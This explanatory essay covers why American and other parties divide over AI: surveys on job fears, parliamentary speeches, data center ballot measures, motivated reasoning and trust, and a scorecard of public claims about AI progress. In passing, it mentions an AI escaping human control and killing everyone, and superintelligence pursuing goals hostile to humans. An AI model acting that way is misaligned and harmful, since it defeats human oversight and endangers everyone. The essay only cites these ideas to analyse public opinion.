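Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians directly about those expectations for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. YouGov conducted the survey in November 2023, according to *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026). The questions included whether AI would complement or replace workers, whether it would raise or lower wages, and whether companies would hire more or fewer people.

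They then used latent class analysis, a method that looks for hidden groups of people with similar patterns of answers. It works roughly like this:

1. The researchers assume that the population contains a certain number of groups, and that each group has its own probability of giving each answer.
2. A program searches for the group sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the answers people actually gave.
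3. For each respondent, the program calculates the probability of belonging to each group.
4. The researchers repeat this with different numbers of groups, choose the number that describes the data best without needless complexity, and give the groups names.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In one, 90% say that AI will replace workers and 80% say that it will lower wages. In the other, the shares are 20% and 30%. Someone who gives both of these answers belongs to the first group with probability

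(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92.

The program doesn't use the person's party or job, so it can't build in a party difference. But it will find groups even when opinions vary smoothly, much as one could divide people into "short", "medium" and "tall".

Borwein and colleagues identified four groups. "Complementers" see AI as a tool that makes workers better at their jobs, and "Substituters" see it as a replacement for workers. "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the effects its promoters promise, while "Uncertains" don't know what to expect.

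People who saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs also predicted how people voted and divided them along existing party lines. Magistro reports that Substituters were significantly more likely to favor automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and immigration restrictions.

This set of policies doesn't align with either American party. Democrats are usually friendlier to taxes and regulation, and Republicans to immigration limits, though all three would protect people who already have jobs from competition from machines or immigrants. Among prominent figures in the AI debate, Steve Bannon probably comes closest to wanting all three.

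The study supports the idea that expected gains and losses shape people's opinions about policy, but those opinions could also shape what people expect to gain or lose. Someone who votes for a party that attacks big companies may conclude that those companies will use AI to replace workers. A single survey can't distinguish between these possibilities. Magistro's next project, described in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. It can show whether the expectations or the opinions come first if it interviews the same people each time.

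Beliefs about AI may also reflect a person's general outlook. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) applied the same method to Latin American surveys from 2017 to 2023. Fear of losing jobs to AI was consistently highest among "Disillusioned Pessimists", who were gloomy about the economy and distrusted institutions. Such people might expect to lose from almost any large change.

### Left and right in other countries

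If interests explain why the parties disagree, parties with similar voters should take similar positions in other countries. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find 5,317 speeches about AI and work and to record how each speaker expected AI to affect workers and what the speaker wanted done about it. They didn't give the model the speaker's party family. In a check of 538 speeches, the model's classification of whether a speech was about AI and work matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

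The table covers the speeches that took a clear view. One speech could describe both a threat and an opportunity.

| Party family | What AI means for work | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Investment and adoption |
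| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Investment and adoption |

The left is more worried than the right about AI and work in many countries, as it now is in the United States. In *Political Ideology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Labor Markets*, Hunter (2026) studied interviews, speeches and debates by party members in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 2016 to 2025. Hunter found that ideology significantly affected their concern about job losses and their support for regulation.

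Two of Chueri and Törnberg's results fit poorly with an explanation based on interests. Compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income, made up only 2.3% of the responses that speakers proposed, while investment and adoption made up 55.2%. Political economists had expected the losers from new technology to demand compensation. Radical-right politicians also talked about AI much as mainstream conservatives did, even though earlier research found that workers threatened by automation are more likely to support the radical right. Chueri and Törnberg think parties fit AI into what they already say, so a nationalist party talks about national strength and a socialist party about exploited workers.

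Interests could still explain the radical right's calm about AI if robots threatened factory workers, who often vote for the radical right, while AI mostly threatens office workers, who often don't. But that wouldn't explain Bannon and Josh Hawley, who attack AI companies on behalf of working people and have no obvious counterpart in the foreign radical right that Chueri and Törnberg describe.

The comparison is limited because AI and work took up less than 1% of parliamentary speech even in 2026, so what looks like a party's position may be the view of a few enthusiastic members. The word "regulation" can also mislead, because the largest share of the discussion about it concerned copyright and the creative industries (36.1%), and only 13.0% concerned algorithmic surveillance and control of workers. The study doesn't cover superintelligence, and it ends months before the American quarrel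 of September 2026.

The difference between politicians and the public may matter as much as the one between left and right. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, 66% of people in the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with similar results in the United States, Germany and Italy. Yet most of the parliamentary parties mainly wanted to speed up AI adoption, so politicians on either side could win over many worried voters. In Canada, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians with 5,510 of their constituents, and found systematic differences in how the two groups expected AI to affect companies, consumers and workers.

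### Data centers as a local cost

Data centers are the clearest case in which interests override party. On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local data center measures, and voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

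Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Piqua, Urbana and several other Ohio towns banned data centers outright. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 20,000 American homes. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

Voters objected to data centers mostly for local reasons, not because of what AI can do. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use and local control, and Trapnell adds water, noise and strain on the grid. These problems depend on where a person lives, so Republicans and Democrats near the same data center can both object to it, whatever they think about superintelligence.

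Supporters argue that data centers bring economic growth and tax revenue to stagnant regions, as Fortune (2025) reported. Whether a town gains overall depends partly on how much of the tax it collects. Suppose a data center would owe $5 million a year in taxes to a town of 10,000 households and would raise each household's electric bill by $15 a month. The tax is worth $500 per household each year and the higher bills cost $180, so the town gains. If officials waive 80% of the tax to attract the project, the tax is worth only $100 per household and the town loses.

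Tax breaks for data centers are common. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research institute, found that they cost ten states more than $100 million a year each, and Texas and Virginia more than $1 billion each. Much of the benefit goes to data center companies' customers and shareholders, who mostly live elsewhere. During the 2026 legislative sessions, lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict the tax breaks, and eight states passed one.

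People can also oppose the same data center on different principles. A conservative may object to an outside company overriding local control, while an environmentalist may object to a new source of pollution. By April 2026, the backlash had spread through Republican and Democratic states, and at least 11 states had considered bills to restrict or ban data center construction, according to Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026).

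That month, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Trump had backed a data center project, approved restrictions on future ones by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). The ballot was secret, so there is no count by party, but if Republicans cast half the votes, at least a third of them must have supported the restrictions, even if everyone else did too.

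Democrats still object to data centers more than Republicans do. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* reports a Wisconsin poll in which 77% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. There was also a 15-point gap between the parties on the Annenberg survey's July question about building data centers nearby. Local costs can explain why majorities of both parties object, but not why Democrats object more, unless Democrats live closer to the sites.

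The ballot results also exaggerate national opposition. Measures like these usually reach the ballot where a project has already angered people, so the 41 communities are far from a random sample. The results don't show that data centers decide elections for higher office either. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centers a central theme of his campaign, called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won Husted's seat. But Democrats did well across the country that day, and Brown might have won on prices or health care alone.

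### What interests leave unexplained

People's jobs and education change slowly, but party opinion on AI has changed fast. In the surveys reported by Anderson and Bishop, concern about AI fell by 9 points among Republicans between 2023 and 2025 and rose among Democrats. If people without a college degree were 10 points more likely than graduates to be concerned, the share of Republicans with a degree would have had to rise by 90 percentage points in those two years for education alone to explain that drop.

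Workers' interests can change as AI improves, even if they stay in the same jobs. As AI got better at writing and programming, office workers, many of whom are Democrats, had more to lose. This could explain why Democrats became more worried, although the number of jobs AI has eliminated so far is disputed. It doesn't explain why Republicans became less worried over the same period, since AI wasn't making their jobs more secure.

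Which party holds power may explain part of the change. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, after allowing for ideology, country and year. In the United States, Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and Democrats had caught up by the summer after Trump returned to office. But most of the rise in Democratic concern since 2021 came before 2023, under Biden.

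Interests explain the least about why people disagree over the largest dangers. An AI system that escaped human control and killed everyone would be equally bad for a Republican electrician and a Democratic lawyer, so their jobs give them no reason to disagree about how serious that risk is. Yet in September 2026, Republicans and Democrats differed by 24 points on the seriousness of AI's risks.

Even where stakes differ, politicians choose which ones to emphasize. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, argues that either party could in theory end up for or against AI, because each could appeal to AI's economic and geopolitical benefits or to the jobs it might destroy. Many Democratic voters use AI at work, and many, often the same people, do work that it might take over.

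## Biased reasoning or different trust?

Two people can read the same news about an AI system and end up further apart. One explanation is motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. Another is that both people reason well but don't trust the source equally. The difference matters because better evidence should bring together people who merely trust different sources, but it may do little for people who don't want to be convinced.

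### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that politics distorts reasoning comes from an experiment with 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed each person a small table of invented results. For some people the table was about whether a skin cream cured a rash. For others it was about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the problem with these figures:

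| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control (about 75%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without it (about 84%), so the cities with gun control did better. Comparing only the counts, 223 and 107, gives the opposite answer because the table includes more cities with gun control. Swapping the column headings reverses the right answer.

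Fifty-nine percent of the participants got their problem wrong. On the skin cream problem, people who were good with numbers did much better than people who weren't, and politics made no difference. On the gun ban problem, people were more likely to find the right answer when it supported their political side's position. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people who scored low on a numeracy test and 45 points among those who scored high.

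Kahan and colleagues think this happens because people use their skill selectively. A liberal who concludes at first glance that gun control failed has a reason to look again, and if she is good with numbers she will find the mistake. If she first concludes that it worked, she stops there.

They call this "identity-protective cognition", and argue that it can make sense for the individual. One voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she could lose her friends' trust if it offends them. They also say it is rare, because few factual questions come to signal membership in a group. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example.

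Most attempts to reproduce the finding about numeracy have failed. Even in the original data, the 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of 16 points. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans from a randomly recruited panel, on five topics including guns, immigration and taxes. People who were better with numbers were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the bias was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference could be due to chance. Of the ten independent teams that Stagnaro and colleagues list, one, in Australia, reproduced the original result, six failed to, and three had mixed results.

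The new study did replicate the simpler finding that politics affects how people read data. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side, or about 8 points after accounting for their prior beliefs about the topic. This bias is modest, but it could add up over years of reading the news.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this in four studies. In one experiment, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then read about a policy to address it. When the policy was a carbon tax or another regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much.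 When the policy relied on the free market, 55% did. Democrats' answers were the same either way.

Liberals did something similar in an experiment about violent break-ins. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The samples were small, at 120 to 188 people per experiment. If 40 Republicans read each climate policy, the margin of error on the 33-point difference is

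1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78/40 + 0.55 × 0.45/40) ≈ 0.20,

so the true effect could be anywhere from 13 to 53 points. Later studies found similar effects but less consistently. Brookfield (2016), in *Motivated disbelief in immigration policy*, asked 50 students about harm to undocumented workers after they had read about either a strict or a lenient immigration policy. Conservatives who read about the lenient policy gave estimates about 13 points lower for the share of injured workers who went without proper care, but their estimates of wage theft didn't change. In *Not my pandemic* (2021), an experiment with 438 Americans, conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the message emphasized government regulation.

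The result most directly relevant to AI comes from *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025). In four experiments, Kafka and colleagues paired issues on which the parties didn't differ with a liberal or conservative remedy, and the parties then split over how important or worrying the issues were. Some people played a problem down because they disliked the remedy, and others showed what the researchers call "solution attraction", exaggerating the problem because they liked the remedy.

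### Does any of this apply to AI?

Solution aversion fits the timing of the party split over AI's dangers. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their ban about two weeks before YouGov found the wide gap on how serious AI's risks are. YouGov's question was much like those that Kafka and colleagues asked. Republicans who dislike federal bans may have played down the danger, and Democrats who like strict regulation may have played it up. People on the left could also find a new reason to doubt the danger if they hear that the remedy is an antitrust waiver for the biggest AI companies.

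But Donald Trump called the danger a hoax in the same weeks, so the timing can't show whether people were reacting to a remedy they disliked or following his lead. Most Republicans also told the Annenberg survey that the government had done too little to regulate AI, so many of them have no general aversion to regulation that could bias their view of the danger.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Everyone would read the same account of AI agents breaking into a company's computers, followed at random by a proposal for either federal licensing or compulsory private insurance. They would then estimate the chance of a much worse attack within five years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the share of Republicans who think such an attack likely, researchers would need about

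(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.10² = 392

Republicans for each proposal, several times as many as Campbell and Kay had.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes fairly close to testing identity-protective thinking about AI. Researchers told some people about Democratic candidates who had used AI deceptively and told others the same about Republicans, to see whether people discount such news about their own party. The outcomes included support for an immediate halt to the development of powerful AI. This design can show whether partisans excuse their own side's use of AI, which is a different question from whether they misjudge what AI can do.

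Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, philosophers and students at a Boston University lab, argue that motivated reasoning affects both AI's critics and the people selling it. They think Elon Musk and Sam Altman probably believe their own forecasts, but that they have a motive to, because they have so much to gain. In their view, writers, artists and professors accept weak arguments against AI because they feel threatened by it. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

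Some of these critics also face the social pressure that Kahan and colleagues describe. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he was posting less on the social network Bluesky because discussing AI there had become so fraught. A left-wing journalist replied, "Maybe we can chase him off the goddamn earth too," according to Transformer. Anyone who saw this exchange could learn that praising AI on Bluesky draws hostility.

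Kumar and colleagues argue for their claim but don't test it, and they acknowledge that a biased person can still be right. They also mention a more charitable explanation, that many critics have only used models several years out of date. These critics would be wrong about current systems even if they had no motive to be.

Motivated reasoning should also be weaker about AI tools that people use at work than about distant dangers. A programmer who wrongly believes that AI can't write code may fall behind her coworkers, but a voter who is wrong about superintelligence is no worse off for her mistake, since her opinion has almost no effect on whether anyone builds it.

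### When two people trust the company differently

Differences in trust can cause a large disagreement even when nobody is biased. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that a new AI system can find serious security flaws on its own. The company that built the system then announces that it can.

Ana thinks the company would make this announcement with 90% probability if it were true and with 10% probability if it were false. Her new estimate should be

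(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

Ben also thinks the announcement 90% likely if the claim is true. But he remembers the metaverse, and thinks the company would say the same thing with 80% probability if it were false. His new estimate should be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

They started with the same opinion and heard the same news, and neither made a mistake. Yet they now differ by 37 points. More announcements don't help much. If two other companies make similar announcements about the same kind of ability, and each announcement is independent of the others, the results are:

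| Announcements | Ana | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| One | 90% | 53% | 37 points |
| Three | 99.9% | 59% | 41 points |

Ben would need 19 announcements to become as confident as Ana was after one. If the companies are copying one another, he learns even less from the later announcements.

Suppose that Ana and Ben can both watch the system attempt a test they designed themselves. They agree that it has a 95% chance of passing if it has the ability and a 5% chance if it doesn't. After it passes, Ben's estimate rises from 59% to 96% and Ana's stays above 99%. The gap shrinks from 41 points to about 4 because how they read the new evidence doesn't depend on the company's honesty.

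Some real evidence about AI is like this test. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's AI, Claude. Anthropic had an obvious interest in announcing the proof, but a computer can check every step, and people outside the company ran that check. Someone who believes nothing Anthropic says can still accept that the proof is correct.

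Even this check doesn't completely remove the need for trust. It shows that the proof works, but not how much of it came from Claude and how much from the mathematician. Most people also can't run or read the check, so they rely on mathematicians who can. The check still helps Ben if he trusts mathematicians more than he trusts Anthropic.

Dated predictions are another kind of evidence people can check. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. These forecasters weren't selling AI, but that didn't make them right. If a company's checkable claims keep turning out to be true, Ben should also lower his estimate of how likely it is to make a false one.

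Surveys show that trust differs by party. OpenAI's reputation is better among Republicans, and in 2025 Republicans trusted the government to regulate AI more than Democrats did. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses survey data to examine whether trust in the government, AI companies and AI itself predicts support for slowing development or banning some advanced systems. It controls for political orientation, which helps separate trust from ideology. But support for a slowdown or ban is a policy preference, and a person can want a ban whether they believe AI is strong or weak.

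Differences in trust explain the views of left-wing critics better than those of ordinary Democrats. Emily Bender and Cory Doctorow discount AI companies' warnings as well as their boasts, as people who distrust the companies would. But in 2025, Democratic voters were about as likely as Republicans to expect superhuman AI, so distrust of the companies evidently didn't make most of them doubt that it was coming.

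The two explanations also overlap, since people can distrust a source because they dislike what it says. The best way to separate them is to present evidence that requires no trust and see whether a party gap remains. The gun-control table did this, because participants only had to say what its numbers showed, and the gap in the large replication was about 9 points. An equivalent table about AI might show how many companies had more break-ins among those that use AI agents and those that don't.

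### What the experts disagree about

*Why They Disagree*, the study of the Lex Fridman podcast, suggests that disagreement over AI among specialists is not mostly about facts that people can check today. If it were, better tests could settle much of it. The study first appeared in December 2025, and a September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

Koçak and colleagues had two language models independently break each guest's argument into premises. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. The models added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unstated. For each pair of opposing arguments, they then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

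A type of premise could cause many disagreements just because people mention it often, so Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises (shown here in brackets).

| Type of premise | Human extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
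| Current facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

On extinction and jobs, experts disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected given how often they made forecasts, and about current facts much less than expected. For example, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate some jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether the economy would adjust without government help. Values seemed to matter more in disagreements about relationships, such as whether a chatbot's company can count as real human connection, but this part of the study was too small to be sure.

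The central disagreement about extinction is whether AI is more like a machine that people design or something that grows in ways they can't foresee. Twelve speakers made the most common pessimistic argument, that a superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Ten optimists saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals.

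These results don't rule out motivated reasoning. Forecasts are the easiest premises to adjust to fit a conclusion one likes, because nobody can check them yet. A person who wants AI to be safe will find it easier to predict slow progress than to deny that a program passed a test yesterday. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views.

The study suggests that disagreement over AI could narrow, because events will show whether the forecasts were right and research can test the causal claims. Koçak and colleagues warn that these disagreements may harden into conflicts of identity and value. If that happened, even an accurate forecast might change few minds.

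### Did the optimists leave the universities?

People can also disagree because they listen to different experts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research program at the University of Cambridge, told Transformer that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately gone into industry, partly because companies have the computing power they need. If so, university researchers are now more skeptical than the field as a whole, and people on the left, who tend to trust universities over companies, hear mainly from skeptics.

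A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of 1,000 university researchers expect rapid progress, and companies hire 60% of these optimists and 20% of the skeptics. Industry then has 300 optimists and 100 skeptics, while universities keep 200 optimists and 400 skeptics. Optimists would make up 75% of industry researchers but 33% of university researchers, even though nobody had changed their mind.

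The claim is plausible, but neither Ó hÉigeartaigh nor Transformer gives any figures for it. Transformer also overstates it by saying that the people who stayed are "by definition" more skeptical. They are more skeptical only on average, and only if the optimists were more likely to leave. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is a professor in Montreal and takes the prospect of dangerously powerful AI as seriously as anyone in industry.

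The views of industry and university researchers could also diverge after people change jobs. Company researchers see models that the public hasn't seen, which would be a good reason to listen to them, but owning shares and working among believers could bias their judgment. A survey comparing the two groups at one time couldn't distinguish these effects from optimists leaving universities for companies. Researchers would have to ask the same scientists for forecasts with specific dates before and after they moved, and then see whose forecasts came true.

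Slow publication could mislead readers of academic work even if universities had as many optimists as companies. Suppose a journal article about AI's abilities appears 15 months after the release of the model it tested. According to Williams, the length of software tasks that the best systems can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, the newest systems could handle tasks about 13 to 32 times as long by the time the article appeared. Its readers could be badly misinformed about those systems even if it described the old model accurately.

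### How far the climate comparison holds

Transformer's comparison of left-wing dismissal of AI to conservative dismissal of climate change holds for some claims about what AI can do now. The two subjects also have more in common than the arguments people use. Both are too technical for most people to judge alone, so people have to decide whom to trust. Government regulation is the most widely discussed remedy for both, which gives some conservatives a motive to doubt the danger.

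Climate scientists have measured rising temperatures for decades and agree that human activity is the main cause, but AI researchers don't agree on whether people could lose control of a superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. So the closer parallel to denying that the Earth has warmed is denying that AI can write working software, rather than doubting a forecast of human extinction. Some sceptics accept what AI can do and that progress is rapid, but expect AI to transform the world more slowly than the boldest forecasts. Williams calls this "responsible AI scepticism". It is like accepting that the planet is warming while arguing about how much it will warm by 2100.

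AI companies also have different incentives from oil companies. Oil companies had a reason to play down the harm their product does, so a warning from one of them would have gone against its own interests. AI companies can gain from a reputation for building something powerful, so their warnings are harder to interpret. People who learned from the climate debate to distrust industry may reject AI companies' warnings along with their advertising.

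The party division over AI is also much newer than the one over climate change, which goes back decades in American politics. As recently as 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. If Kahan and colleagues are right that bias takes hold once a belief signals group membership, many voters may not yet be defending a party identity when they reason about AI.

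## Do the claims about present ability match the record?

By December 2026, two popular claims about AI had turned out to be false: that it only rearranges old text, and that it stopped improving in 2025. The first came mainly from the left, and the second from both the left and the right. Critics who said AI makes confident mistakes were right. Nobody knows yet how many jobs AI has eliminated, although people in every coalition have talked as if they knew.

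### The claims and how they fared

Each claim in the table below is a public statement by a named person or publication, made at a roughly known time, about what AI could do, how fast it was improving, or its effect on jobs and markets. The table has at least one claim from each of the four political positions and from the AI companies. Where opposing coalitions spoke about the same subject, it includes claims from both.

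These are well-known claims rather than a random sample, so counting the verdicts wouldn't show which side is right more often. "Untestable" means that whether the claim is true depends on how a word is defined, so no experiment could settle it.

| Claim | Holder | Date | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots only rearrange fragments of existing text | *The New York Review of Books* | By February 2026 | AI has proved theorems that nobody had proved before | False |
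| Language models will never "understand" anything | Tyler Austin Harper, a left-wing writer at *The Atlantic* | Summer 2025 | No test could settle it | Untestable |
| Progress is slowing with GPT-5 and will stall | *n+1* | September 2025 | The length of tasks AI can do has kept doubling every few months | False |
| Imminent human-level AI is "effectively proven wrong" | Sriram Krishnan, White House official | By September 2025 | GPT-5 was in line with the earlier trend | False |
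| AI companies keep overtaking one another | David Sacks | August 2025 | Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI | True |
| People must check what AI produces | Sacks, and Cory Doctorow on code | August and December 2025 | OpenAI withdrew three of its October math papers within days | True for most uses |
| AI will write 90% of code within six months | Dario Amodei | March 2025 | The share was about 40% six months later | False |
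| AI is starting to beat people at almost all intellectual tasks | Amodei | Summer 2025 | In math, it had only matched the best high school students | False when he said it |
| Current models can greatly accelerate AI research | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | September 2026 | Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, but the cause is in dispute | Probably true |
| AI will not replace your job | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | 2025 | Some writers, artists and translators have lost work, but the overall effect is unknown | Undecided |
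| Predictions of mass job loss are "overhyped" | Sacks | August 2025 | Same as above | Undecided |
| AI works "against the working man" | Josh Hawley | September 2025 | Writers and artists have lost work, but the effect on other workers is unclear | Undecided |
| The investment is a bubble | *n+1* and Doctorow | Late 2025 | Neither gave a date for the crash | Undecided |

### Does AI only rearrange old text?

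*The New York Review of Books* wrote that chatbots "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of earlier writing and "do not transcend them", in a passage that Transformer quotes. If the fragments are single words, this is true of nearly every human author too. The claim is interesting only if it means AI can't produce an idea or an argument that nobody has written down before.

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of claims about present ability, because a model can't copy a proof that doesn't exist. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A system that only strung together plausible phrases would fail at the first line that didn't follow from the earlier ones.

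Because Alpöge guided the approach, that proof alone can't show what AI does without an expert's help, but it was one of many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

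Many of the results came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. Most took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000 each.

Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general rule. djbinder found a similar share among AI's solutions to the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures are evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples because a fast computer can try a great many cases.

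A better defense of the claim is that the proofs combine methods people had already invented. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote that he found his favorite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and recalled the common saying that human mathematicians also apply the same few tricks again and again. If combining known methods in a new way counts as rearranging, then so does most mathematical research, and the word no longer describes a limit on what AI can do.

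The related complaint about plagiarism is harder to dismiss. Henry Wilton, another mathematician in the same collection, objected that OpenAI's models learned to reason from papers his colleagues had shared for free. He could be right that this is unfair, even though the proofs are new.

Kumar and colleagues criticize the left's weaker arguments about AI, but they also wrote in 2026 that models on their own are "incapable of cutting-edge research". That is no longer true of mathematics. It may still be true of many other subjects, and new theorems don't show that AI can run a hospital or a newsroom. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expects some eventually (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

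None of this bears on Harper's claim that language models will never "understand" anything, which, like Bender's argument about meaning, depends on a definition.

### Did progress stall after GPT-5?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many people. In an editorial the following month, *n+1* predicted that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". The editorial also called AI "the weak, narrow, crude machine", in a passage that hsu.cy (2025) reposted.

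Krishnan, at the White House, drew a similar conclusion. He wrote that the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that equals human reasoning) had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong", as Zvi (2025) reported in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. Krishnan and *n+1* relied on the same event despite their opposite politics. Karpf argued in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* that the rapid growth had been the steep part of an S-curve, which always flattens.

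It was weak evidence even then, because GPT-5 was only a small improvement on the models just before it partly because OpenAI had been releasing new models much more often. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that one intermediate model had come out between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a similar total improvement arrived in smaller steps.

The evaluation group METR has a measure that makes the total easier to see. Researchers time skilled people on a range of software tasks, then find the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Epoch AI, a research group, reported that this length was 25 times greater for GPT-5 than for GPT-4. The two releases were 29 months apart. Since 25 is about 4.6 doublings, the length doubled every

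29 / 4.6 ≈ 6.3 months,

slightly faster than the average of seven months since 2019. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time for 2025 alone at about 135 days, though it also described progress that year as free of very large jumps.

The evidence since then counts much more strongly against the prediction. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's updated figures in early 2026 implied that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.5 months, and Williams still gave the rate as three to four months in November. At that pace, the tasks became 11 to 25 times as long in the 14 months after *n+1*'s editorial, whereas they would have stayed about the same length if progress had stalled.

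Krishnan's claim could be true in a narrow sense. Zvi accepted that GPT-5 was some evidence against human-level AI arriving within six months or a year. But Krishnan called the idea that human-level AI was imminent "proven wrong" without saying how soon "imminent" meant, and one model in line with the trend couldn't prove the idea wrong.

### What slowed down, and what sped up

*n+1* did have a point about pretraining, the first stage of AI development, which teaches a model to predict text. Companies measure the result by the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

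*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the figures for METR. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

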